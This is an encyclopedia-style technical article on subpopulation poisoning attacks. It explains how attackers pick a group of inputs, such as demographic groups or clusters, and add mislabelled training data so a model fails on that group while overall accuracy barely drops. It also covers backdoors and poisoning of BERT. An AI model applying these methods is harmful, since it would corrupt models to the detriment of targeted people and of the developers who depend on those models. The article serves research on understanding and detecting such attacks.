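# Subpopulation poisoning attacks on machine learning models

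## What a subpopulation attack is and why overall accuracy hides it

A subpopulation poisoning attack corrupts a machine learning model's training data so that the model fails on one natural group of inputs but still works on nearly everything else. The group might be photographs of green cars, or census records of people with a certain level of education. The attacker adds a small number of misleading examples before training. The trained model is then likely to mislabel an ordinary photograph of a green car, even though the attacker has not altered the photograph.

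Subpopulation attacks are a form of data poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly, as any adversarial attack during the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning is possible because developers collect training data from far more sources than they can check. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so anyone with a few Reddit accounts could have added pages to the training data. According to NIST, even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

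Jagielski, Hand and Oprea introduced the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019, and tested it on a single table of census records. A longer paper with the same title, by Jagielski, Severi, Pousette Harger and Oprea (2020), appeared at the ACM computer security conference CCS in 2021. It extended the attack to images and text, and most later work uses its definitions.

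### Between one input and all of them

Before 2019, researchers mostly studied two extremes of poisoning. In an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to do badly on everything. This often requires poisoning 10% or 20% of the training data, and NIST notes that developers can usually detect such attacks by watching standard performance metrics. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to get one known input wrong, or a short list of them. This is hard to notice, but it affects only those inputs.

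A subpopulation attack falls between these extremes. The attacker does not know which green cars the model will meet after deployment, so the poison has to work on green cars in general. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already attacked an image classifier's predictions on green cars, but they targeted a specific set of pictures and never tested other green cars. Jagielski and colleagues count only errors on group members the attacker never saw. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, acknowledge that an attack on a group can look like a targeted attack on a long list of points. They distinguish the two because the group attacker does not care about any particular point.

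Backdoor attacks also generalise to new inputs, but they rely on a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and gives those images a chosen label, so the model learns to connect the two. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that made the idea widely known, a traffic sign classifier misclassified signs that carried the pattern and classified clean signs normally. Someone has to put the pattern on the sign, so a backdoor attacker needs control over both training and testing, as Oprea and Severi (2021) point out in *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*. A subpopulation attacker needs control over only the training data, because the attack targets inputs that already belong to the chosen group and no trigger has to be added.

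| Attack | Inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong | Inputs that should stay right | Must the attacker alter inputs at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All inputs | None | No |
| Targeted | A known input or short list | Everything else | No |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger added | All inputs without the trigger | Yes |
| Subpopulation | Any member of the group, including unseen ones | Everything outside the group | No |

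*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies subpopulation attacks as targeted attacks rather than as a separate category. This is defensible if "targeted" means aimed at anything less than the whole distribution.

### The definition

Let D be the clean training set and A the learning algorithm. The attacker adds a poisoned set D_p. Training on D alone would give a clean model f, and training on D together with D_p gives the poisoned model f′. The attacker also fixes a filter function F, a rule that returns 1 if an input x belongs to the target group and 0 if it does not. The rule can match annotated features or pick out a cluster of similar inputs. For a fresh example with input x and correct label y, the two quantities of interest are:

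Target damage = Pr[f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

Collateral damage = Pr[f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. The attacker wants high target damage and near-zero collateral damage with as few poisoned points as possible. Experimenters estimate both on a test set that was not used to train the model or build the attack. Either can be negative, which means the poisoned model did better on that part of the test set.

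At the extremes of this definition, the attack is targeted if F selects a single input and an availability attack if F selects every input. The formulas count any wrong label as a success, but an attacker may want a particular one. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a version in which the model must classify green cars as "birds". With only two labels, these goals are the same because each input has only one wrong label.

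### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in the 2021 paper can add points to the training set but cannot remove or edit existing ones. The attacker never sees the victim's training data or the trained model's parameters, and cannot change the inputs the model receives later. The attacker has auxiliary data, a separate collection from the same distribution as the victim's, and enough computing power to train a comparable model on it. Jagielski and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and loss function (the quantity that training minimises), but drop the assumption about architecture in one experiment. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *Poisoning attacks*, call this a gray-box setting. The attacker in the 2019 paper knew nothing about the learning algorithm.

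This attacker is weak by the standards of the poisoning literature, where many attacks assume full knowledge of the data and model. Two of the assumptions still favor the attacker, and one of them is the amount of auxiliary data. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the experimenters split the 50,000 training images equally between the attacker and the victim. A real attacker might have far fewer images, or images that differ from the victim's in unmeasured ways.

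The other is control over labels. The basic attack adds ordinary members of the group with a wrong label, which works only where contributors label their own data. They don't always do so. In malware detection, NIST notes, outsiders can submit files, but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other external methods.

Researchers measure the size of an attack by its poisoning rate α, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points in the target group. At α = 1, the attacker adds one poisoned point for every clean one in the group. If the group makes up a share γ of the data, the poison amounts to about αγ of the clean training set, so matching a 1% group point for point takes poison equal to only 1% of the dataset. Some later experiments use α for a different kind of attack. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) has the attacker relabel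 existing members of the group, so α = 1 means flipping the labels of half of them, which removes clean points as well as adding poisoned ones.

### Why the average barely moves

Every input is either in the group or outside it, so a model's overall error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on the two parts:

Overall error = γ × (error inside the group) + (1 − γ) × (error outside the group)

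Writing this down for the poisoned model and for the clean model, and subtracting, gives the change that the attack causes:

Change in overall error = γ × target damage + (1 − γ) × collateral damage

If an attack raises the error rate by 60 percentage points on a group that makes up 1% of the data, without affecting accuracy on the rest of the data, overall error rises by 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 points. A model that was 90% accurate would then be 89.4% accurate. Even if the model got every member of the group wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most one point.

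A developer would struggle to notice a 0.6-point drop in accuracy. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives an accuracy near 86% a standard error of about 0.35 points. The developer also has no clean model to compare against, because f exists only in the researcher's experiment, and sees only the accuracy of f′, which looks reasonable. Testing the group separately would reveal the damage if the developer knew which group to test.

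The first term of the formula is also the share of all inputs that are in the group and newly misclassified because of the attack. An attack that barely lowers overall accuracy therefore affects few inputs in total. Jagielski and colleagues encountered this tradeoff when they varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400. With too few clusters, the loss in overall accuracy may become noticeable, but with too many, each group holds so few inputs that the attack hardly matters. Even a few errors are serious when they are concentrated on one kind of person or object.

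The second term gets less attention but often matters more. Its weight, 1 − γ, is close to one, so each point of collateral damage lowers overall accuracy by almost a full point. For the larger of the two CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 paper, at α = 1, the five hardest-hit groups had about 180 clean training images each out of 25,000, so γ was roughly 0.7%. Their error rose by 61.6 points on average, which added less than half a point to the overall error. Mean collateral damage was 1.3%, which added 1.3 points. About three quarters of the lost accuracy therefore came from outside the targeted groups.

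The imbalance was greater with a large model that judged gender from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Collateral damage averaged 2.9%. The clean model got only 3.7% of faces wrong, so the attack raised the overall error to nearly 7%, and a developer who compared the model with an earlier version might well have investigated. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. On film reviews, one poisoned model did slightly better outside the target groups than the clean one (a collateral damage of −0.29%), which the poison is unlikely to have caused. Still, someone has to measure collateral damage each time before claiming, as summaries of the attack usually do, that overall accuracy is unaffected.

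*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) leaves this term out. Dahme presents as a general bound that an attack on one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, which is true only if the attack does no net harm to accuracy on the other classes. Dahme's experiment used sound recordings of traffic, about 2.7% of them trucks. After 48 truck recordings were relabelled as cars, the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, and overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

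That result looks too good. If the clean model had recognised the trucks, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points. Either the clean model already misclassified most of them in some other way, or something else offset the drop. The results also include a run with 192 relabelled trucks, although the training set held only about 182. The experiment illustrates how a model can fail on a rare class without a visible drop in overall accuracy, but its numbers are weak evidence.

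### How researchers score the attack

A dataset yields dozens of possible target groups, and the damage varies widely among them. Since the 2019 paper, researchers have by convention attacked the groups one at a time, ranked them by target damage, and reported the average over the top few. Jagielski, Hand and Oprea reported the top 1, 3 and 6. The 2021 paper reports the "worst" 1, 5 and 10, usually out of about 100 clusters.

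The reported damage depends heavily on how many groups are included. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters of faces in a small UTKFace model at α = 2, the worst-hit cluster lost 55.6 points of accuracy, while the average loss was 33.5 points across the worst five and 29.4 across the worst ten. These figures assume that the attacker can target any group and picks the most vulnerable ones. An attacker who wants to harm a specific group may do less damage, because groups differ in how vulnerable they are.

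Even the perfect picker would do somewhat worse than the tables suggest, because the ranking uses the same test results that the tables report. Some groups rank high partly by chance, not only because they are vulnerable. Suppose that 100 groups each have 25 test members, that the clean model gets all of them right, and that the attack's true effect is to lower accuracy by 20 points in every group. Chance alone would spread the measured losses with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the largest would be about 40 points. Averaging over five or ten groups reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

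The real test groups were probably small enough for this to matter. For the UTKFace clusters, the worst-group figures at the three poisoning rates were 22.2%, 22.2% and 55.6%, or two ninths, two ninths and five ninths. When the attacker chose groups by age and ethnicity instead, the worst figure was exactly 40.0% at all three rates, although the amount of poison quadrupled, as would happen with a group of five or ten test faces. On the census data, the worst group chosen this way lost 31.1 points at α = 0.5, 46.7 at α = 1 and only 25.0 at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the unpredictability of neural network training, but having only a handful of test records in a group would have a similar effect.

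Averages over all groups of a given size help show whether the damage to the worst-hit group is typical. Gupta and colleagues divided online comments and celebrity photographs into groups by annotated attributes, and found that the smallest groups in the two datasets lost only about 4 and 9 points on average, even at high poisoning rates. Larger groups could lose much more, including one of 5,541 comments that lost 79 points. High damage is therefore not just a result of picking out the worst-hit groups, but a worst-group figure is a poor guide to how much an arbitrary group would lose.

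Rose and colleagues instead fixed the damage, requiring the model to get at least half of the group wrong, and searched for the smallest poisoned set that would achieve it. The size of that set measures how hard the group is to attack. They had first tried requiring every member to be wrong, but the result then often depended on a few outliers. They computed the score for thousands of groups instead of a chosen few. They express the poison as a fraction of the whole clean training set, so comparing it with α requires dividing by γ.

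## Choosing the group by features or by clusters

The basic subpopulation attack adds mislabelled members of the target group to the training data. It has no mechanism to protect the rest of the data, so it relies on the group being distinct enough to contain the effect. The attacker therefore controls collateral damage mainly through the choice of group.

The 2019 paper by Jagielski and colleagues illustrates this with two circled groups of points and a linear classifier, which separates classes with a straight line. The classifier could misclassify every point in one circle without changing any other prediction. Any line that misclassified every point in the other circle would also change the predictions for a large share of the remaining points.

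Rose and colleagues describe a group that is hard to attack even though it lies close to the boundary between the classes, where a small shift should change the group's predicted class. Points from outside the group surround it on all sides, and the clean model classifies them confidently. Moving the boundary across the group means moving it across these neighbours too. During training, the neighbours' correct labels pull the boundary back, so the attacker needs more poison, and a successful attack causes errors on the neighbours as well.

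Separability also depends on the model. A linear classifier can't relabel a group in the middle of a class without also relabelling some of the points around it. A neural network can, but only if its internal features distinguish the group from its neighbours. If a network represented green cars and blue cars identically, it would have to give them the same label, so poisoning could not make it misclassify only the green ones.

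Jagielski and colleagues proposed two ways to choose the group to attack, FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch. FeatureMatch selects data points that share specified features, while ClusterMatch clusters the data and selects one of the clusters.

### FeatureMatch

In FeatureMatch, the attacker lists some annotated features and the values each may take. The group is every input that matches on all of them. If f is the list of features and V_i is the set of allowed values for feature i, the filter function is:

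F(x) = 1 if x_i ∈ V_i for every i in f, and 0 otherwise

For example, an attacker who wants to harm Black men would require race to be "Black" and gender to be "male". Jagielski and colleagues also count an older attack by Schuster and colleagues as FeatureMatch. It corrupted the machine translation of any text that contained a chosen word.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. Rose and colleagues got 4,338 groups by forming every combination of up to three categorical features in the UCI Adult dataset, a table of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each added feature also makes the groups smaller. The 2019 experiments used combinations of race, gender and education level and kept only the 35 groups with between 10 and 100 records in the attacker's data.

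The annotations used to define a group can be part of the model's input, as in a census table, but they don't have to be. The UTKFace model classifies gender from pixels alone, but the dataset also records each person's age and ethnicity, and Jagielski and colleagues used those two labels to define groups. The most vulnerable group was people over 60 in the dataset's "Other" category, which covers Latino and Middle Eastern faces. The attack lowered the model's accuracy on them from 100% to 60%, compared with a drop of 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

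Jagielski and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise age and ethnicity without being explicitly trained to. In this experiment, they trained only the last layer of VGG-16, a network already trained to classify general photographs. The layers below never changed, so whatever separated older faces from younger ones must have been there before any training on UTKFace.

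Groups may still be harder to attack when the model has to infer the features that define them. Gupta and colleagues, who used only annotated groups, compared groups that made up about 3% of the training set in three datasets. The largest model lost up to 80 points of accuracy on such a group in Adult, where the defining features are columns of the table. The figure was around 35 points for online comments, where a few specific words define the group, and around 25 for celebrity photographs, where the model has to infer hair colour or age from the image. This pattern fits Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that explicit features make a group easier to corrupt, but it could have other causes, because the datasets also differ in size, task and the type of model used.

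### ClusterMatch

Most datasets have no annotations beyond the labels. ClusterMatch replaces them with clusters that an algorithm finds in the attacker's own auxiliary data. In the 2021 paper, the procedure for images runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, on the auxiliary data.
2. The attacker passes each auxiliary input through the surrogate and records the activations in a late layer. Inputs that the network treats alike get similar activations, even if their pixels differ.
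3. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses these activations to 10 numbers per input, by keeping the 10 directions along which the data varies most.
4. The k-means algorithm divides the compressed points into k = 100 clusters. It places 100 centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle.
5. The attacker picks one cluster as the target.

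Write h(x) for the surrogate's activations on input x, P for the PCA projection, c_1 to c_k for the centres, and t for the chosen cluster. The filter function is then:

F(x) = 1 if c_t is the centre closest to P(h(x)), and 0 otherwise

The rule applies to any new input, so experimenters can use it to find the cluster's members in the test set. It also assigns every input to a cluster, even an input that resembles nothing else in that cluster.

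The 2019 version was simpler and ran k-means directly on the census records, without a surrogate or PCA. Later researchers have used similar versions. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) splits Adult into 20 clusters, and Rose and colleagues split each of their synthetic datasets into 16. They then kept only the members of each cluster with a negative label, so that every point in a target group had the same correct label. *Spattack* (2025), an attack on groups of users in recommender systems, also uses clustering, but to expand a set of items rather than to pick the victims.

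The fifth step is harder for a real attacker, who has to choose a cluster before the victim trains the model. An experimenter can rank the clusters after attacking them. The attacker could test clusters beforehand by poisoning part of the auxiliary data and measuring the damage on the rest, but testing 100 clusters once each means training 100 models. Even the experimenters found this too slow for BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews, so they attacked only a sample of clusters, chosen for low, medium or high model confidence.

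### Which layer, how many clusters and whose model

To find the best layer for clustering, Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images at six depths of a small convolutional network and attacked the resulting groups. The five worst-hit groups lost an average of 18.7 points of accuracy when they clustered the raw input, and 32.7 points when they used the last layer. Damage mostly rose with depth in between, and they used the last layer from then on.

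Their explanation is that a representation more useful to the model is also more useful to the attacker. Part of the gain may also come from how closely the clusters match the label classes. Images with similar pixels can show different things, such as a white plane and a white bird against the same sky. The attack gives all its poisoned points in a group one label, and in a mixed cluster that label will already be correct for some members. The network separates the classes most at its last layer, so clusters there should be closer to a single class.

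The number of clusters mattered much less, and target damage hardly changed between 50, 100, 200 and 400. An attacker who can add only a few points can therefore use more, smaller clusters. The average cluster held 500 of the attacker's images with 50 clusters and about 63 with 400, so at the same poisoning rate the smaller cluster needs an eighth as many poisoned points.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know that the victim uses VGG-16 and builds the clusters with ResNet-50 instead. At α = 2, the worst five groups lost about 16 points, compared with 62.7 points when the clusters came from VGG-16. A group that is compact and well separated in one network is apparently much less so in another.

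That is still a serious loss for the people or objects in the group. But the most striking ClusterMatch results therefore involve an attacker who knows what kind of model the victim will train. This is realistic when the victim starts from a popular pretrained network, which the attacker can also download, but less realistic when a company designs its own.

### How the two methods compare

Jagielski and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets, using label flipping (ordinary group members with a wrong label) on both. The table gives the average target damage over the worst five groups, in percentage points.

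| Dataset | α | FeatureMatch | ClusterMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 0.5 | 14.3 | 19.1 |
| UCI Adult | 1 | 21.0 | 34.3 |
| UCI Adult | 2 | 19.5 | 36.7 |
| UTKFace | 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| UTKFace | 1 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| UTKFace | 2 | 19.2 | 33.5 |

They conclude that ClusterMatch tends to do better when both methods are available. At α = 2, it does almost twice as much damage on both datasets. But at the two lower rates, it has no advantage on the face dataset.

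The comparison on faces also favours ClusterMatch because it had more groups to choose from. Four age bands and five ethnic categories make at most 20 FeatureMatch groups, whereas ClusterMatch had 100 clusters. Averaging the worst five therefore means taking the top quarter of the FeatureMatch groups but only the top twentieth of the clusters. If damage followed the same bell curve under both methods, the top five of 20 groups would average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the top five of 100 about 2.0. ClusterMatch would appear stronger even though its typical group was no easier to attack. An attacker who is free to choose a group does benefit from having more options, but this advantage is weak evidence that clusters are better groups.

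The evidence from Adult is better. ClusterMatch leads there at every poisoning rate, and the 2019 experiment gave the same result with nearly equal numbers of clusters (31) and feature groups (35). At α = 1, the top six clusters lost an average of 42.7 points, compared with 16.9 for the top six feature groups. That experiment clustered the raw records, so the attacker didn't need to know the victim's architecture.

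In the 2019 results, attacks on clusters caused more collateral damage than attacks on feature groups. The highest collateral damage was between 2.4% and 3.1% for the top clusters, depending on how many the average included, and between 0.6% and 1.4% for the top feature groups. Jagielski and colleagues call the damage for clusters slightly higher, but 3 points could be enough to draw attention. If clusters are easier to attack because they stand apart from the rest of the data, attacks on them should cause less collateral damage, not more. Either the clusters were less isolated than this argument assumes, or something else made them vulnerable.

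### Groups that an attacker could name

An attacker with a particular victim in mind may have little use for the most vulnerable cluster. Jagielski and colleagues looked at examples from the clusters in UTKFace. One cluster contained mainly older white men, and another mostly older white women. A third contained mostly men with beards or darker skin, and possibly some white men photographed in poor light. An attacker is unlikely to set out to harm the people in the third cluster, because people don't usually think of them as a group.

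Rose and colleagues also note that their clusters have no natural meaning. They used clusters for synthetic data to study many different shapes and positions. For the census data, they grouped people by features instead, because they reasoned that a realistic attacker would target people such as middle-aged service workers or women with college degrees. Gupta and colleagues chose annotated groups for the same reason, although they considered such groups harder to poison.

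An attacker can look through the clusters for one that overlaps with the intended victims, as the 2019 paper suggests, but the overlap limits the damage. If a share s of the named group falls inside the attacked cluster, then:

Damage to the named group = s × (damage to members inside the cluster) + (1 − s) × (damage to members outside it)

Suppose a cluster contains 30% of the older white men in a dataset, and the attack raises the error on those men by 50 percentage points without affecting the rest of them. The error on all older white men then rises by 15 points. FeatureMatch raised the error by about as much when it directly targeted white people aged 30 to 45, who were far from the most vulnerable group. Part of the poison in the cluster attack also goes towards misclassifying the other people in the cluster.

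ClusterMatch suits an attacker who doesn't need a particular group to fail. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to disrupt the recognition of street signs by self-driving cars. This attacker can use clustering to find the signs that are most vulnerable. So can a competitor who wants to make a product look unreliable, by finding its most vulnerable groups. An attacker who knows which group to target but has no annotations could instead train a detector to recognise its members, as *(A)iSpy* does.

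Named groups are also vulnerable to FeatureMatch attacks, though less dramatically. On Adult, an attack at α = 2 lowered the model's accuracy on Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. Target damage counts errors, but assessing the danger to a group also requires knowing the direction of those errors, because an error isn't always harmful. Five of the six most vulnerable feature groups in the 2019 experiment consisted of white men with little education, and the poisoned model overestimated their incomes. If a bank used the model to approve loans, these men might benefit. The sixth group was highly educated white women, whose incomes the model underestimated.

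### Choosing targets for attacks on fixed inputs

Clusters also help with targeted attacks on a fixed list of inputs. Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that one altered training image could change a model's predictions on many test images. They attacked 30 photographs of the same dog and chose the alterations with influence functions, which estimate how a training point affects the model's loss on a test point. The attack caused the model to misclassify 53% of the photographs.

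Jagielski and colleagues asked whether a better choice of photographs would make this easier. They formed twenty sets of 30 dog images from a public collection, ten at random and ten with ClusterMatch, and attacked each set with a single poisoned image. Target damage averaged 0.60 over the five most vulnerable clusters and 0.24 over the five most vulnerable random sets. Successful attacks on clusters took an average of 250 rounds of optimisation, or about half an hour, compared with 380 for random sets and 2,000 in the original experiment.

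Under both methods, the model got all 30 images wrong in the most vulnerable set, a damage of 1.0. The five random sets averaged 0.24, so the damage for the other four totaled only 0.2. The attack therefore worked completely on one random set and barely at all on the rest, and the figure of 380 rounds almost certainly comes from a single run. For the clusters, the other four sets averaged 0.5. Clustering didn't raise the maximum damage, but it made a successful attack more likely. The comparison with the 2017 experiment is weaker, because even the random dogs in the new collection were easier to attack than the original ones.

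Jagielski and colleagues repeated the test with gradient matching instead of influence functions. This attack slightly changes training images so that learning from them pushes the model towards the desired mistake. Choosing the 30 targets by cluster helped here too, improving the attack's results by 86% on average.

A cluster could make a good list of targets for either of two reasons. Its members resemble each other, so a change to the model that flips one is likely to flip the others. Or the cluster may gather images that would be easy to attack one at a time. Images differ enough in how easy they are to attack to make the second reason possible. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes one by one, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes,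 with poison equal to 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images would be easy targets without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the planes that were hardest to classify and 47.28% of the time on the easiest. Some of the hard images needed little or no poison because the clean model already misclassified them often.

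The clean score predicts an attack's success much better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger, at −0.51, for another attack, Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the score did not consistently predict success.

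Xu and colleagues attacked single images, so their results can't show why clusters are easier to attack. A direct test would compare each cluster of dogs with a set of unrelated dogs that are just as hard to classify. If the clusters were still easier to attack, the likely reason would be that their members resemble each other.

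## Poisoning a group by flipping labels

The simplest way to poison a chosen group is to copy real members of the group, give the copies a wrong label and add them to the training data. Researchers had already used this method, called label flipping, to lower a model's overall accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues restricted it to inputs that pass the filter function.

### The procedure

For a group with m clean training points, the 2021 attack runs as follows:

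1. The attacker chooses a poisoning rate α, which sets the number of poisoned points at αm.
2. The attacker draws αm members of the group from the auxiliary data.
3. The attacker gives all of them the same label t, which differs from the label most of the group has. If there are several wrong labels to choose from, t is the one with the highest loss, meaning the one a clean model considers least likely.
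4. The attacker adds these points to the victim's training set. The clean members of the group stay there with their correct labels.

The experimenters counted the group's members in the victim's data, m, so that they could attack every group at the same rate, but a real attacker has to estimate m, for instance from the group's share of the auxiliary data. The attacker may also have too few points to use as poison. If the auxiliary set is as large as the training set, it holds about m members of the group, and an attack with α = 2 needs twice that many. The 2019 algorithm reused the same points, but a developer who checks for duplicates would easily find the copies.

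In the 2019 version, Jagielski and colleagues flipped each point's own label instead of giving all the points one label. The two versions differ when a group has mixed labels. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 members have a low income and 20 a high one, and the model must give the whole group its more common label. Flipping individual labels at α = 1 adds about 80 "high" labels and 20 "low" ones, so the two labels tie at 100 each. With a single label, 61 poisoned points marked "high" are enough, because they bring the "high" total to 81 against 80 "low" labels.

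Mixed labels also limit the damage. After the flip, this model misclassifies the 80 low earners but correctly classifies the 20 high earners it previously got wrong. The error rate rises from 20% to 80%, a target damage of 60 points. If a share q of the group has the majority label, the target damage of such an attack is at most 2q − 1.

### Why the damage stays mostly inside the group

Training on a wrong label changes parameters that the model uses for every input. Whether the damage spreads to other inputs depends on how closely they resemble the poisoned ones.

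The mathematics is simplest when only the last layer of a network is trained. Let h(x) be the features that enter this layer for an input x, and let x_p be a poisoned point with label t. Write p for the model's predicted class probabilities on x_p, e_t for a vector with 1 in position t and 0 elsewhere, and η for the learning rate. Leaving out bias terms, one training step on x_p changes the class scores of any other input x by:

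Change in scores = η × (e_t − p) × (h(x_p) · h(x))

The wrong label determines which class gains. The last factor, the dot product of the two inputs' features, determines how much the prediction for x changes. It is large when x has features similar to those of the poisoned point and near zero when they have little in common. To keep collateral damage low, the filter therefore has to select a group whose features differ from those of other points. Training on correctly labeled points outside the group then only has to reverse a small change.

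*Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this directly on lung scans. The experiment used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model computes from each scan. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from these numbers with 99.4% accuracy. As the researchers flipped the cancer labels of more of the men, the gap between the sexes in the share of cancers detected approached 100 percentage points. Transforming the embeddings to remove information about sex and age cut the accuracy of predicting sex to 64.7%, and the same attack then produced a gap of at most 4.6 points.

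A small gap doesn't prove the poison was harmless, because it could have worsened predictions for both sexes equally. In that case, removing the information would have shifted damage from the targeted group to the other group.

Harm also spreads beyond the targeted group when the boundaries between groups are not sharp. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled pneumonia cases as normal in a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, one demographic group at a time. Attacking patients aged 60 to 80 also made the model miss more pneumonia in patients aged 40 to 60, whose chests presumably look similar. An attack on female patients under 20 hardly affected them on the researchers' vulnerability score, but it harmed male patients of the same age. The score compares each group with the model's overall performance, so it can't detect harm that affects all groups equally.

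Label flipping works on images, text and tables because it leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, a poisoned film review is a real review with the wrong rating, and a poisoned census record describes a plausible person. Methods that optimise the poisoned points have to adjust the inputs gradually, which is easy for pixels but difficult for words or a category such as marital status.

Flipping also doesn't require a model trained by gradient descent. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, studied naive Bayes, a classifier that scores each label by multiplying how common the label is by how common each feature value is among examples with that label. Their attack adds members of one group with only the favourable label and members of another with only the unfavourable one. It also balances the label counts and randomises the other features, so that these factors cancel. Chan and Tong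 prove that with enough poison, the classifier predicts the label from group membership alone. The proof sets no upper limit on the amount of poison needed, so it doesn't establish whether an attack at α = 1 would succeed.

### Adding points and relabelling them

Gupta and colleagues instead flip the labels of αm / (1 + α) of the group's m existing training points. For a group of 300 at α = 2, that leaves 200 wrong labels and 100 correct ones. The 2021 attack would keep all 300 correct examples and add 600 mislabeled ones.

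Both cases have two wrong labels for every correct one, but the damage figures aren't comparable. Adding points triples the group's weight in training, which helps the poison outweigh correctly labelled neighbours outside the group. Relabelling keeps the weight the same and removes two thirds of the correct labels. It also requires fewer poisoned points. In a group of 300, making wrong and correct labels equal in number takes 150 relabelled points or 300 added ones.

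Anyone who can contribute labelled data can add points, but relabelling requires control over the victim's labels. A dishonest annotator or compromised training software would have that control. The software described in *(A)iSpy*, for example, rewrites a cluster's labels in memory during the last two passes over the data.

The medical papers also relabel points, but they report the share f of labels flipped. The corresponding α is f / (1 − f), so flipping 75% of the labels gives α = 3. Both papers flipped all the labels at their highest setting, which has no equivalent in the 2021 attack because adding poison doesn't remove the correct examples. Kulkarni and colleagues count only pneumonia cases in f, so for their results the conversion applies only to a group's pneumonia cases, not to the whole group.

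Mixed labels may also partly explain why Gupta and colleagues' attack did less damage on photographs than on comments. They define groups of online comments partly by label, such as "nontoxic" comments about Buddhists, so every member has the same correct label. Their groups of celebrity photographs can include both men and women, and the task is to tell men from women. Because they flip each label individually, the model would have to learn to call the group's men women and its women men, which is harder than learning to give everyone one label.

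### Damage in the 2021 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested label flipping on seven combinations of dataset and model. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch and also fine-tuned all 134 million parameters of a pretrained VGG-16. For UTKFace, they excluded children under 15, used 7,000 faces for training, and trained either the last layer of VGG-16 or all of it. For IMDB, they used 12,500 film reviews for training and fine-tuned either the last block of BERT or the whole model. For Adult, they used a small network with ten hidden units.

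The table shows results for groups chosen by ClusterMatch. Target damage is the average over the worst five groups, in percentage points. Collateral damage is the average for the worst five at α = 1.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Damage, α = 0.5 | Damage, α = 1 | Damage, α = 2 | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, all of VGG-16 | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
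| UTKFace, last layer of VGG-16 | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, all of VGG-16 | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, last block of BERT | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.29 |
| IMDB, all of BERT | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.53 |
| Adult, small network | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

The attacks needed very few poisoned examples. The worst five groups for the fully trained UTKFace model had about 38 training faces each, so α = 1 meant adding about 38 mislabelled faces to the 7,000 clean ones. The hardest-hit group lost 50 points to 29 poisoned faces. The paper's text sometimes understates the amount of poison. It attributes a 66.7-point loss on Adult to 48 poisoned records, but 48 is the size of the group, and the attack would have used about 97 at α = 2.

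Training more of the network made the attack stronger on both faces and reviews. The attack mostly failed when only BERT's last block was trained. One cluster of reviews lost 20.3 points at α = 2, but the other four of the five worst-hit clusters lost only about 2.5 points on average. The IMDB figures may be slightly low compared with the others because they come from a sample of the clusters instead of all 100.

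More poison usually did more damage, but not always. For the fully trained UTKFace model, the accuracy loss in the worst-hit group fell from 50.0 points at α = 1 to 45.5 at α = 2. The average loss over the worst ten Adult clusters fell from 24.0 to 22.4. The 2019 experiments contain a much larger reversal. In one cluster, 78 poisoned records, about 1% of the training set, cut accuracy from 100% to 7.74% at α = 5/3. At α = 2, the worst-hit cluster lost only 66.7 points, so accuracy on the first cluster must have been at least 25 points higher than at α = 5/3.

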